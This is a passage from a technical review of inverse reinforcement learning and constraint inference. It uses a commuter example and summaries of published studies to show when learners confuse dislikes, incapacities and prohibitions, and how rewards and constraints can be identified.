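The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the constraint in the shortest-path example as independent of the environment's rewards and dynamics. Qadri and colleagues show that this isn't generally true of a constraint inferred from behaviour. The learned region can also cover the space just in front of an obstacle, where the demonstrator could no longer avoid a collision. Avoiding this whole region leads to the same optimal policies as avoiding only the obstacle, so even perfect demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

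Suppose a car drives straight towards a tree at 20 metres per second and can only brake. If it slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. A learner that watches careful drivers of this car may infer that nobody should be within 25 metres of the tree at that speed. A car with brakes half as strong needs 50 metres. If it follows the learned constraint and starts braking 25 metres from the tree, it hits the tree at about 14 metres per second.

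A constraint becomes too cautious when transferred to a more capable vehicle, and can become unsafe when transferred to a less capable one. Yue and colleagues' theorem captures part of this problem. It bounds how much reward a transferred constraint might lose, and the bound gets worse as the old and new dynamics become less alike. But the theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments, which is reasonable if the constraint depends on the position of a tree but not if it depends on the strength of a car's brakes.

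### What should carry over to a new setting?

The assumption is also a poor fit for many of the reasons people don't do things. A prohibition should usually carry over to a new setting, but an incapacity should carry over only while it lasts. Suppose three commuters have the same preferences and almost identical records, with no car trips. One has no car, another obeys a court order not to drive, and the third has a car but faces a parking cost of 10 units. The table shows what they would do after two changes, one of which is an emergency that raises w from 1 to 12.

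| Reason for not driving | A friend gives them a car | An emergency makes speed matter far more |
|---|---|---|
| No car | Drives on 66.5% of trips | Takes the bus |
| Court order | Still doesn't drive | Takes the bus |
| Parking costs 10 units | Still almost never drives | Drives on 88% of trips |

A learner that stores a permanent constraint predicts that none of the commuters will ever drive. This is right for the commuter with the court order but wrong for the one who has just received a car. A learner that stores a penalty of 10 units is right only about the commuter with expensive parking. It wrongly predicts that the commuter without a car would drive in an emergency, and would still avoid driving after getting a car.

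Neither learner can predict what happens once the commuter gets a car, because neither has stored what the constraint depended on. The rule "no car trips while the commuter has no car" would give the right predictions, but the trips alone don't reveal that condition.

The usual safety tests would not detect this mistake. They count a violation whenever an agent breaks the original constraint in the new environment, which makes sense for lava or a speed limit. A learner that still ruled out driving after the commuter got a car would record no violations. Tests that also measure reward could show that the learner was too cautious, but only if the new environment had lifted the constraint. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the forbidden squares stayed forbidden.

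Prohibitions don't always carry over either. A speed limit applies to a particular road, and a court order may expire. A prohibition may also apply to only one person. If the court has banned the commuter from driving, an assistant shouldn't offer to rent them a car, but it can still offer them a lift. A lift is just as useful to the commuter who has no car, but a learner that has recorded only "car: forbidden" would withhold it from both commuters.

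## Can rewards and constraints be recovered together?

Most of the methods described so far infer a person's reward from known options, or their options from a known reward. A learner given neither can explain the same behaviour in several ways. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on 73.1% of trips and walks on the rest, and the learner isn't told whether the commuter has a car or what they care about. The table shows three explanations and what each predicts. In the table, hating cars means driving has a reward of −10, however fast the car is.

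| Explanation | Today | The bus speeds up from 1 to 1.5 | Someone lends the commuter a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes speed, has no car | Bus on 73.1% of trips | Bus on 81.8% | Drives on 66.5% |
| Indifferent to speed, prefers the bus to walking, hates cars | Bus on 73.1% | Bus on 73.1% | Almost never drives |
| Likes speed, hates cars | Bus on 73.1% | Bus on 81.8% | Almost never drives |

No realistic record of today's trips would distinguish these explanations, but lending the commuter a car would help. If they like speed but lack a car, there is only a 0.4% chance that they would leave the borrowed car parked five mornings in a row. If they hate cars, they almost certainly would. However, a commuter without a driving licence would also leave it parked, so the loan tests only whether lacking a car was the obstacle.

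Adding a faster bus would test whether the commuter likes speed. The learner would need roughly 100 trips to distinguish 73.1% from 81.8% by two standard errors. This experiment wouldn't test anything about the car, so the learner may need both experiments to find the right row.

### Which rewards fit when the constraints are known?

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study an easier problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and has to infer only the reward. They ask which rewards would still fit the person's behaviour if the learner knew that behaviour perfectly.

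Some ambiguity exists even without constraints. Pick any number η for each state, and add this to the reward of every action:

η(current state) − γ × expected η(next state)

Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel except for η at the starting state, which the person can't change, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. For example, a learner might infer a reward that subtracts 10 when the commuter boards a bus and adds 10 on arrival (ignoring discounting). If every bus arrives, the two cancel, and the learner can't detect either from the commuter's behaviour.

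Cao and colleagues showed that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward for a noisily rational person without constraints. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general states and actions, including continuous ones. In this more general setting, the reward can also take any value in situations that the person has no chance of encountering.

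Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that constraints add further ambiguity when they are active, meaning that the person is exactly at the limit. For a noisily rational person, the rewards that fit are

a reward inferred by ignoring the constraints + any potential shaping + any non-negative multiple of each active constraint's cost

In the parking permit example from the last section, the permit covered at most 10% of trips, and the commuter drove on exactly 10%. A learner that ignores the permit would infer a reward of −0.88 for the car, with the bus at 1 and walking at 0. For a learner that knows about the permit, every value from −0.88 upwards fits, including the true value of 2, because a commuter who liked driving more would still be limited to 10%. If the permit covered up to 80% of trips, the commuter would drive on 66.5%, which is below the limit, and the learner could recover the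 car's reward exactly.

These results also depend on the assumed form of noise. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's model, the person maximises reward minus a regularisation term, which penalises predictable behaviour. With an entropy-based term, the person is noisily rational and sometimes takes each available action, so the frequency of each action reveals its reward. They also try a term based on squared probabilities. With that term, a person facing rewards of 0 and 2 always chooses the better action, and would still do so if the worse action's reward were −2,000. Part of the precision of ordinary IRL therefore comes from an assumption about people rather than from their behaviour.

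The learner can reduce the ambiguity by considering fewer rewards. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition for exact recovery: no nonzero reward in the allowed class may be a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs. In the permit example, separate rewards for each option fail this condition, because a change to only the car's reward is indistinguishable from the permit's cost. A reward with a single weight on speed meets the condition. The learner gets w = 1 from the ratio of bus trips to walks, and infers that the car is worth 2.

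The restriction helps only if the learner is right about the constraints. When the learner wrongly believed that the commuter had a car, the same restriction led it to infer w = −0.41.

### When does the recovered reward transfer?

If half the buses start breaking down, the learner's imaginary commuter still pays 10 to board but gets the refund only half the time, so the bus appears to cost an average of 5 more than it really does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in one environment is guaranteed to transfer to all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Without restrictions on the reward, a learner can't guarantee such a match in any environment with more than one state.

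They tested this on a grid of 36 squares. The agent earned reward in two squares and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted regions. Some learners were given these limits and others ignored them. Some could place rewards only on the 20 squares along the edge, which meets the condition for exact recovery, while others could place them anywhere. The table shows how far each learner's policy fell short of the best achievable value, which includes a bonus for entropy.

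| Learner | Shortfall with the original limits | Shortfall after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, rewards on edge squares | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards on edge squares | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row behaved almost correctly at first because it could build the limits into its rewards. It did worst once the limits were gone, because it kept avoiding places the agent could now visit.

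All four learners had exact information about the demonstrator's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the number of demonstrations a learner needs when it has only samples. With 36 features no larger than 1, the bound is about 23,000 demonstrations for the learner to come within 0.1 of the best value with 95% confidence. This guarantees only that the learner behaves well in the original environment, so the learned reward could still be wrong.

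Narrower assumptions can make transfer easier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the dynamics under which behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer even if the learner never fully identifies the reward.

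### Can simplicity decide between the explanations?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) consider a learner that has to infer this as well. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with many such pairs. Someone who takes the bus may like buses and plan well, hate buses and plan so badly that they always choose what they hate, or have no preferences and take the bus by reflex.

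Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't identify the true pair of preferences and faults by picking the simplest one, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Once the learner has described the behaviour, it needs only a short extra instruction to add that the person wants to do exactly that, or that the person would do it whatever they wanted.

This argument also covers unknown option sets if we treat the option set as part of the planner. For example, one planner chooses among all three ways of getting to work, and another chooses only between the bus and walking. We can't use simplicity to decide between explanations of the commuter's choice either, because "likes speed, has no car" and "likes speed, hates cars" each add one fact to a preference for speed.

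The ambiguity is much smaller, though, if we keep the assumption of noisy rationality and vary only the options. Under Luce's rule, the ratio of bus trips to walks fixes the difference between their rewards, whatever else is available. No option set would make these trips fit a commuter who prefers walking. It is still unclear why the car is missing. The ambiguity is worse for a perfectly rational person, because any reward fits if we assume they had only the options they took.

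Unlike planners, options can also be checked without relying on behaviour. Vehicle records may show whether the commuter owns a car, but no such record shows how well they plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner needs simple assumptions that it can't derive from behaviour. For the commuter, it would be enough to assume that they care only about speed when choosing how to travel. The trips then imply that w = 1 and that the car is unavailable. A modest assumption can therefore produce a unique answer, but that answer will be wrong if the commuter also hates cars.

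### Deciding what may count as a preference

Methods that infer rewards and constraints together all need some assumption of this kind. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) allows the reward to contain only goals. Its method divides a single demonstration into segments, each with one goal, and the reward is 1 when the robot reaches that goal and 0 everywhere else. Any other regularity in a segment can become a constraint. For example, if a tool stays at roughly the same distance from a pipe, the method can require that distance to stay within a margin, set by the designer, of its average for the segment.

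The method doesn't need the number of segments in advance. Its prior favours adding to existing segments but always leaves some chance of creating a new one. The method then repeatedly samples the segments, goals and constraints, each conditional on the others, and keeps the combination that comes up most often.

Park and colleagues tested the method in simulated navigation and tool-handling tasks, and report that it generalised better than earlier IRL methods. They also demonstrated it on a real robot arm. In one task, they showed the robot a clamp moving along a straight pipe, and it then had to move one along a pipe with several bends. Giving each segment its own goal and constraints suits this task, because the alignment between clamp and pipe matters only while the clamp is on the pipe. But the method cannot represent a demonstrator who keeps a certain distance because they like it.

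Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, let the designer choose which features count as part of the task. Their method works as follows:

1. It uses IRL to infer an overall reward from the demonstrations.
2. It looks for a task reward, built only from the chosen features, that explains as much of the behaviour as possible.
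3. It treats the rest of the overall reward as the negative of a constraint's cost.
4. In a new task, it combines this cost with a new task reward, and sets the limit at the highest cost in any step of the demonstrations.

In one simulation, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting the object more than 15 degrees. The only task features were the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything the demonstrations implied about tilting had to go into the constraint. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. Jang and colleagues then tested it in 6,000 new environments with three types of object, and it succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs. They report an advantage of up to 72% over the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues.

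In two other simulations, the robot had to keep a set distance from a wall or maintain pressure on a surface. The new method had the lowest violation rates throughout. Jang and colleagues also separately tested the constraint-learning rule from Park and colleagues' method. Its success rate in the tray task dropped sharply with new objects, and it often broke the constraints in the other two tasks.

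A robot arm trained on 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object also carried a T-shaped one. These results are encouraging for transfer, but the assumption was true by design, because Jang and colleagues chose the constraints themselves, used trained controllers as demonstrators and kept the constraints the same in every test.

Liu and Zhu's *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (2022) uses maximum likelihood to infer both the reward and the constraints. The designer supplies one list of features for the reward and another for the constraints. For each candidate constraint, an inner calculation finds the reward weights that reproduce the demonstrators' average features. An outer calculation then adjusts the constraint to make the demonstrations more likely. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a two-level calculation of this kind would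 still leave infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint. Assuming that both are weighted sums of features gives the inner calculation a single answer.

Liu and Zhu designed the method for several learners who each hold some of the demonstrations and can't share them. They tested it in simulations and proved that the learners come to agree and approach a stationary point, where small changes to the constraint no longer improve the likelihood. That point may not be the best one overall, let alone the true constraint. The guarantee is also weak in practice, because the error bound for the inner calculation shrinks with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it could mean going from a thousand steps to a trillion. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) reverses the two levels, putting rewards in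 the outer one, and lets demonstrations arrive one after another.

Suppose a designer gave Liu and Zhu's learner speed as the only reward feature and car use as the only constraint feature. For the commuter without a car, it would correctly infer w = 1 and a constraint against driving. It would infer the same for a commuter who likes speed, owns a car and hates driving it, because only the constraint can represent the dislike.

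### Using the conditions for an optimum

Another approach, inverse optimisation, uses the conditions that the best choice under constraints must satisfy. Suppose a driver prefers speed a, the cost of driving at speed v is (v − a)², and we observe them driving at exactly 100 km/h. At the best permitted speed, either the cost is as low as it can be or a limit stops the driver from lowering it further. If a = 100, no limit is needed to explain the driver's speed. If a = 130, going faster would reduce the cost at a rate of 2 × (130 − 100) = 60 per km/h, so a limit must be stopping them. This rate is the limit's multiplier, the extra cost per km/h that would make the driver choose 100 km/h without the limit.

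The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this balance for any number of variables and constraints, and require the multiplier to be zero for any constraint the solution hasn't reached. In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) use the conditions to infer straight-line boundaries. They look for the constraints and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the conditions at every point of the demonstrations, and add constraints one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry do.

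They also show that exact recovery is possible, but the learner has to know how many constraints there are and when the demonstrator is at the boundary of each one. It also needs enough independent points on each boundary to determine it, just as two points determine a line. In simulations, Papadimitriou and Li's method inferred less restrictive constraints than a recent alternative and was about as safe.

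However, Papadimitriou and Li assume that the learner knows the objective. If it didn't, every preferred speed from 100 km/h upwards would fit the driver's behaviour. They mention an earlier method that uses the same conditions and can handle some uncertainty about the objective.

The driver example suggests when rewards and constraints could be recovered together. If the same driver goes at 130 km/h on another road, they must prefer at least that speed, and something must be holding them back on the first road. Behaviour where the constraint doesn't apply reveals the preference, which then reveals the constraint where it does. This requires the preference to be the same in both places. Someone who enjoys speed on motorways but not on country lanes could produce the same record without any speed limit.

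### Evidence from other agents

Some recent methods use evidence from more than one agent. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies robots that work with a physically coupled partner whose constraints they don't know. In one setting with two robot arms, using both robots' behavior roughly halved the error compared with using only the constrained robot's. When the arms could also move around, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. These results concern only constraints, and the method doesn't have to work out whether the partner can't do something or prefers not to.

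*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to recover both rewards and constraints. It assumes that everyone faces the same hard constraints but has their own reward weights, and it sorts unlabelled demonstrations into types of people as it learns. It can only infer constraints on states that nobody visited, so one person driving, for example, would show that cars are allowed. But if nobody drove because everybody hated it, the method could still wrongly infer that driving is forbidden.

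## When is a dislike mistaken for a prohibition?

A learner that takes the reward as given can mistake a dislike for a constraint, for example by inferring that someone who dislikes driving has no car. An IRL learner that overlooks a constraint can make the opposite mistake and infer that someone without a car dislikes driving.

Suppose a second commuter owns a car and cares about speed as much as the first (w = 1), but dislikes driving by 5 units. Driving is worth 2 − 5 = −3 to this reluctant driver, who therefore drives on only 1.3% of trips. Over ten trips, there is an 88% chance that this commuter never drives.

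If the designer of an ICRL method doesn't know about the dislike and supplies w = 1, the learner predicts driving on 66.5% of trips. At that rate, only one in 57,000 ten-trip records would contain no drives. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rules out whichever option has the highest predicted frequency among those that never appear in the record, so it rules out the car.

| Option | Reward to the reluctant driver | Reward the learner assumes | True share of trips | Learner's prediction after ruling out the car |
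|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −3 | 2 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Walk | 0 | 0 | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns are so close that checking the learner's predictions would rarely reveal the mistake. The ten trips are only 1.14 times as likely under the ban as under the true explanation. But the learner never compares the two explanations, because the designer left dislikes out of the reward.

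Recent methods make the same inference. A simulated drive would appear to earn 2 and the bus 1, so Zhang and colleagues' network would learn to forbid driving. Their proof that behaviour that earns more than the demonstrations must violate a constraint doesn't apply here, because the reluctant driver isn't maximising the reward the learner has.

### Where false constraints come from

The reluctant driver's dislike is mistaken for a prohibition mainly because the learner's reward is incomplete. If the reward included the dislike, ruling out the car would remove only 1.3% of the probability. That would improve the fit by 0.013, far below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so their algorithm would not rule out the car, however short the record was.

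More data helps some methods. The chance of seeing at least one drive reaches 50% after about 52 trips and 95% after about 225. One drive is enough to stop Scobee and Sastry's algorithm from ruling out the car, although its predictions would still be wrong.

A network with graded scores, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, would give the car a score of 0.0067, even with unlimited data. That score has the same effect as a penalty of 5, so it reproduces the reluctant driver's behaviour exactly, but anyone reading a score so close to 0 would take it for a ban.

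A small number of demonstrations can produce false constraints even if the reward is right. If a person chooses an option with probability p, the chance that they skip it in all n demonstrations is (1 − p)^n. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rules out an option only if −ln(1 − p) is above the threshold d, so the chance that it wrongly rules out any particular option is less than exp(−dn). With d = 0.1, that chance is below 37% after 10 demonstrations, 0.7% after 50 and 0.005% after 100.

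Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in their simulated grid. They averaged the false positive rate, the share of inferred constraints that were not real, over ten independent sets of demonstrations for each setting. The rate fell as they added demonstrations and rose as they lowered the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the demonstrations very closely even though many of its constraints were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because it fit the behaviour well and gave few false positives once there were enough demonstrations. However, the simulated agents followed exactly the reward that the learner had, so these results don't show how often an incomplete reward causes false constraints.

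A learner can also go wrong by assuming people are noisier than they are. Suppose the reluctant driver has the same preferences but chooses more consistently, with β = 5 instead of 1. They now take the bus on 99.3% of trips and have a 94% chance of taking it ten times in a row. A learner that assumes β = 1 would rule out walking as well as driving. Scobee and Sastry treat β as part of the reward, so for their algorithm this is another case of a wrong reward.

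Finally, an option may be missing from the demonstrations because it was never much use. If the reluctant driver could also take the slow detour on foot, there is a 39% chance that they wouldn't take it on any of ten trips. Scobee and Sastry's threshold prevents their algorithm from ruling out the detour, but a learner that treats everything unfamiliar as forbidden would rule it out. Demonstrations of other tasks where the option is useful could help.

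### Does it help to prefer small constraints?

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the goal of ICRL as finding the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry considered doing this directly by penalising a constraint for each state, action or feature it rules out. But the learner would then have to compare every combination of these. Their small grid has 81 squares, eight moves and three features, which gives 2⁹² combinations (about 5 × 10²⁷), so they add constraints one at a time instead.

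A penalty on the constraint's size would discourage the learner from ruling out the detour along with the car, but the learner would still rule out the car, because a ban on driving is already as small as a constraint can be. For the learner to choose no constraint at all, the penalty for ruling out one option would have to be more than ln(57,000), or about 11. After 100 trips without a drive, which happens 26% of the time, it would have to be more than 109. A penalty that large would also prevent the learner from inferring that the first commuter has no car, because the two commuters' records look the same.

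### Storing a penalty and a probability

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that infers finite penalties instead of bans. The method finds the reward that best explains the demonstrations and subtracts it from the reward the designer supplied. With a long enough record and a separate feature for each option, it would correctly infer a penalty of 5 for driving.

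They then convert each penalty into a probability that the option is constrained:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

Here σ combines the spread of the rewards before and after the penalties. For the reluctant driver, σ is 1.33, so the method would give a 94% probability that driving is constrained. Even an option with no penalty would get 27%. These probabilities measure how large a penalty is compared with the other rewards, but not whether the person is unable to drive, forbidden to or merely reluctant.

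Glazier and colleagues compared their method with Scobee and Sastry's on the same grid, counting any probability of at least 60% as a hard constraint. Their method did better with few demonstrations and about as well with more. On random grids with soft constraints, it almost never added false constraints, even with fairly few demonstrations. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) reports similar results with and without random outcomes. But Glazier and colleagues set every true penalty to 50, when an ordinary step reduced the reward by 4 and reaching the goal added 10, so their results provide little evidence about milder dislikes.

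### What does confidence in a constraint mean?

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level. If the user chooses 90%, the inferred constraint should have a 90% probability of being at least as strict as the true one.

Subramanian and colleagues' learner represents its uncertainty about each path with a probability distribution, for example over the share of people who would judge a lane change safe. It scores the path using a value that the true share exceeds with a probability the user chooses. This score is lower than the distribution's average, which most Bayesian methods would use. Suppose the learner starts by treating every share as equally likely, then receives the equivalent of four examples suggesting that a path is allowed. The average is then 0.83, but the score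 at 90% confidence is only 0.63. After 49 such examples, the two are 0.98 and 0.95. The constraint is therefore stricter when the user demands more confidence or supplies fewer demonstrations.

In Subramanian and colleagues' experiments with 150 demonstrations of the Walker robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, and the violation rate still ended below 20%. They found that confidence levels of 70–80% gave the best balance in their tasks.

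This kind of confidence protects against missing a real constraint but not against inferring one that doesn't exist. The reluctant driver faces no constraint. Any constraint is at least as strict as none, so a ban on driving satisfies every confidence level. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward is known and the demonstrators make no mistakes.

Their way of deciding whether there are enough demonstrations could be more useful here. If the agent's reward under the inferred constraint falls below a target, the user collects more demonstrations and the learner tries again. With the car ruled out, the learner's agent averages a speed of 0.73, compared with 1.58 for someone who has a car and doesn't mind driving. A user who set the target at 1 would keep collecting trips and would probably see a drive eventually. But even after seeing one, the user might never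 stop, because the reluctant driver's own average speed is only 0.75.

### Asking for more informative demonstrations

Instead of simply collecting more demonstrations, a learner can choose which ones to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a learner that works as follows:

1. It finds the points where earlier demonstrations pressed against the edge of the constraint.
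2. It fits a Gaussian process to them, a model that gives both an estimate and an uncertainty for every location.
3. It draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on the edge of each one.
4. It requests demonstrations with starts and goals that are likely to make the route press against those points.

In a quadcopter simulation, this learner correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when it chose starts and goals at random. For the hardest of three constraints on a simulated wheeled vehicle, the figures were 99.6% and 94.9%. It marked fewer safe places as unsafe, and fewer unsafe places as safe, than it did with random choices. But the simulated demonstrators minimised a cost that the learner already knew, so they had no unknown dislikes that it could mistake for prohibitions.

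A learner that asks questions only when it is uncertain might never ask whether the reluctant driver is allowed to use the car. If its only two hypotheses were a ban on driving and no constraint, and it started with even odds, it would assign the ban a probability above 99.99% after ten trips without a drive.

Even if the learner did make a query, it would have to choose the right one. If a new road raised the car's speed from 2 to 3, the reluctant driver would drive on only 3.5% of trips. If the road raised it to 7, driving would be worth 7 − 5 = 2, and they would drive on 66.5% of trips. Someone without a car would never drive at either speed. The learner therefore needs to query situations in which driving offers a large benefit, even if it is already confident about the constraint.

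Papadimitriou and Brown, whose method learns penalties from ranked groups of demonstrations, suggest that future work take the severity of a constraint into account when choosing queries.

### Limiting the value of unfamiliar options

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) doesn't try to infer the constraint. It argues that scoring whole paths can make an agent too cautious, because one unfamiliar step can make the entire path seem forbidden, which leaves the agent no reason to return to safety.

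Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each step separately. A classifier gives each state a score φ between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the demonstrated states. The agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

φ × task reward + (1 − φ) × ln(φ)

SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a demonstrated action in a similar state.

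Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each. Each cell below gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost, where a lower cost is better. Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced the variational method with their benchmark.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational ICRL | Agent that ignores constraints | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
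| Reaching a goal | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 | 27.5; 49 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circling within boundaries | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 | 58.8; 392 | 24.3; 0 |
| Pressing buttons | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 | 19.5; 299 | 14.1; 0 |
| Pushing an object | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 | 1.5; 245 | 7.5; 0 |

On the last two tasks, SafeQIL lost less reward than the variational method, which was so cautious that it failed at both. But the human demonstrators earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks and had no safety costs. SafeQIL therefore gave up reward it could have earned safely, while still breaking constraints. Its safety cost on the button task also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73.

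SafeQIL wouldn't completely rule out driving for the reluctant driver. If the classifier gave driving a score of 0.1, the value of driving would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.1) = −1.87, not far from the true value of −3. But this is partly luck, because the penalty depends on how unfamiliar driving is, not on how much the person dislikes it. Driving would get the same score from the same record for the first commuter, who has no car.

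### Which mistake costs more?

An assistant that wrongly infers that the first commuter hates speed can inconvenience them every day by withholding lifts and sending them on foot.

Wrongly inferring a ban does less damage on ordinary days. The assistant has still learned that the reluctant driver likes speed, so it correctly ranks the bus above walking. Having the car available is worth only 0.013 units per trip to the reluctant driver, compared with 1.09 to the first commuter, as measured by the logarithm of the sum in the choice formula.

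The false ban causes a large loss when circumstances change. In the emergency that raises w to 12, driving is worth 24 − 5 = 19 to the reluctant driver and the bus is worth 12, so they would drive 99.9% of the time. An assistant that had ruled out the car would still offer them a bus ticket. They would lose about 7 units, as much as they would lose from the ban over 500 ordinary trips.

The reluctant driver would drive on half of all trips if each drive brought an extra 4.3 units of reward, so treating the dislike as a ban would be a mistake even without an emergency.

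## What happens when demonstrations are pooled from people with different options?

A city's travel records mix commuters who own cars with commuters who don't. Suppose a learner receives the same number of trips from each group, everyone has w = 1, and the learner assumes everyone could have driven. The average speed is 0.731 for commuters without cars and 1.575 for those with them, so the pooled average is 1.153. The noisily rational model reproduces that average when w is about 0.23.

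| Option | Share of pooled trips | Share predicted at w = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Bus | 48.8% | 32.7% |
| Walk | 17.9% | 26.0% |

The estimate has the right sign but is less than a quarter of the true value for everyone in the record. An assistant that used it would value a lift at only 0.23 more than the bus, when the real gain is 1, and would turn down a lift that cost the commuter 0.5.

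The estimate also depends on how many people own cars. The learner would infer w = 0.65 in a town where 80% of trips come from car owners, and w = −0.15 in one where 20% do. It would infer different attitudes to speed, although the towns differ only in car ownership.

Fitting the groups separately makes this worse. The learner then gets w = 1 for the car owners and −0.41 for everyone else, a difference in taste that doesn't exist. The separate estimates also fit the data better than the shared one, so an analyst who compared the two models would probably think the difference was real. If car ownership follows income, a transport planner might conclude that poorer residents don't mind slow buses.

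### When differences between people help

The same records become very useful if they include car ownership. The learner can then use the right option set for each trip, and it estimates w = 1 from both groups. A hundred trips split evenly between the groups give a standard error of about 0.18, compared with 0.23 for a hundred trips by people without cars.

The learner can also infer something from the mixture that it could not infer from either group alone. If each option has its own reward, the trips of people without cars contain no information about what a car is worth to them. The owners' trips show that a car is worth 2 to owners, so if tastes are the same in both groups, the learner can predict what someone without a car would do with one.

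When people share a constraint but have different goals, the variation helps the learner identify the constraint. Suppose that nobody in a village drives to work, and the learner wants to know whether the road is closed to cars. If the road were open, the reluctant driver, who dislikes driving by 5 units, would still make ten trips in a row without the car 88% of the time. A villager with w = 3 and no dislike of cars would leave the car at home on only 5% of trips. One car-free trip by this villager is therefore better evidence of a closed road than ten by the reluctant driver.

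Pooling fails when tastes and options both vary with the group. People who dislike driving, for example, are less likely to buy cars. Suppose that everyone without a car values driving 5 units less than car owners do. A learner that knows who owns a car, but assumes that tastes are shared, predicts that people without cars would drive on 66.5% of trips if given one. They would actually drive on 1.3%. The records would not reveal the mistake, because the odds of taking the bus rather than walking are the same in both groups. To find it, the learner would need data on the same people before and after their options changed, or on an employer giving out cars by lottery.

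### Identifying a reward from several people

Even when a person's options are known, many rewards can fit their behaviour because of potential shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when demonstrations from a second person remove this ambiguity. The paper assumes that both people are noisily rational and have the same reward, but that their actions have different effects or they discount the future differently.

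Let π₁ and π₂ be the two people's policies, and let v₁(s) and v₂(s) be the total future value, including a bonus for entropy, that each expects from state s. With the noise level set to 1, the reward for action a in state s must equal both of these:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × expected v₁(next state)

log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × expected v₂(next state)

The learner could choose any values for v₁ and get a reward that fits one person, but with two people it has to find values for v₁ and v₂ that make the expressions agree for every state and action. With n states, there are 2n unknowns and one equation for each state–action pair. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The constant can't be determined because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

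The imaginary commuter pays 10 to board a bus and gets it back on arrival. A neighbour with the same payments, whose buses often broke down, would take the bus less often than someone with the same breakdowns but no payments. Observing both the commuter and the neighbour would therefore let the learner rule the payments out.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already given an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check. Checking the new one takes only a standard matrix calculation on the two environments, so a researcher can do it before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated environments, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held for a grid of 100 squares when one agent's moves were random 20% of the time and the other's 40%. In both settings, they recovered the reward up to a constant.

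A learner can't infer some preferences, however many people it observes. For example, commuters can't influence the weather, so a reward for sunny days adds the same expected amount whatever they do. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be fully identified whenever the state includes a variable like this, which changes independently of everything else.

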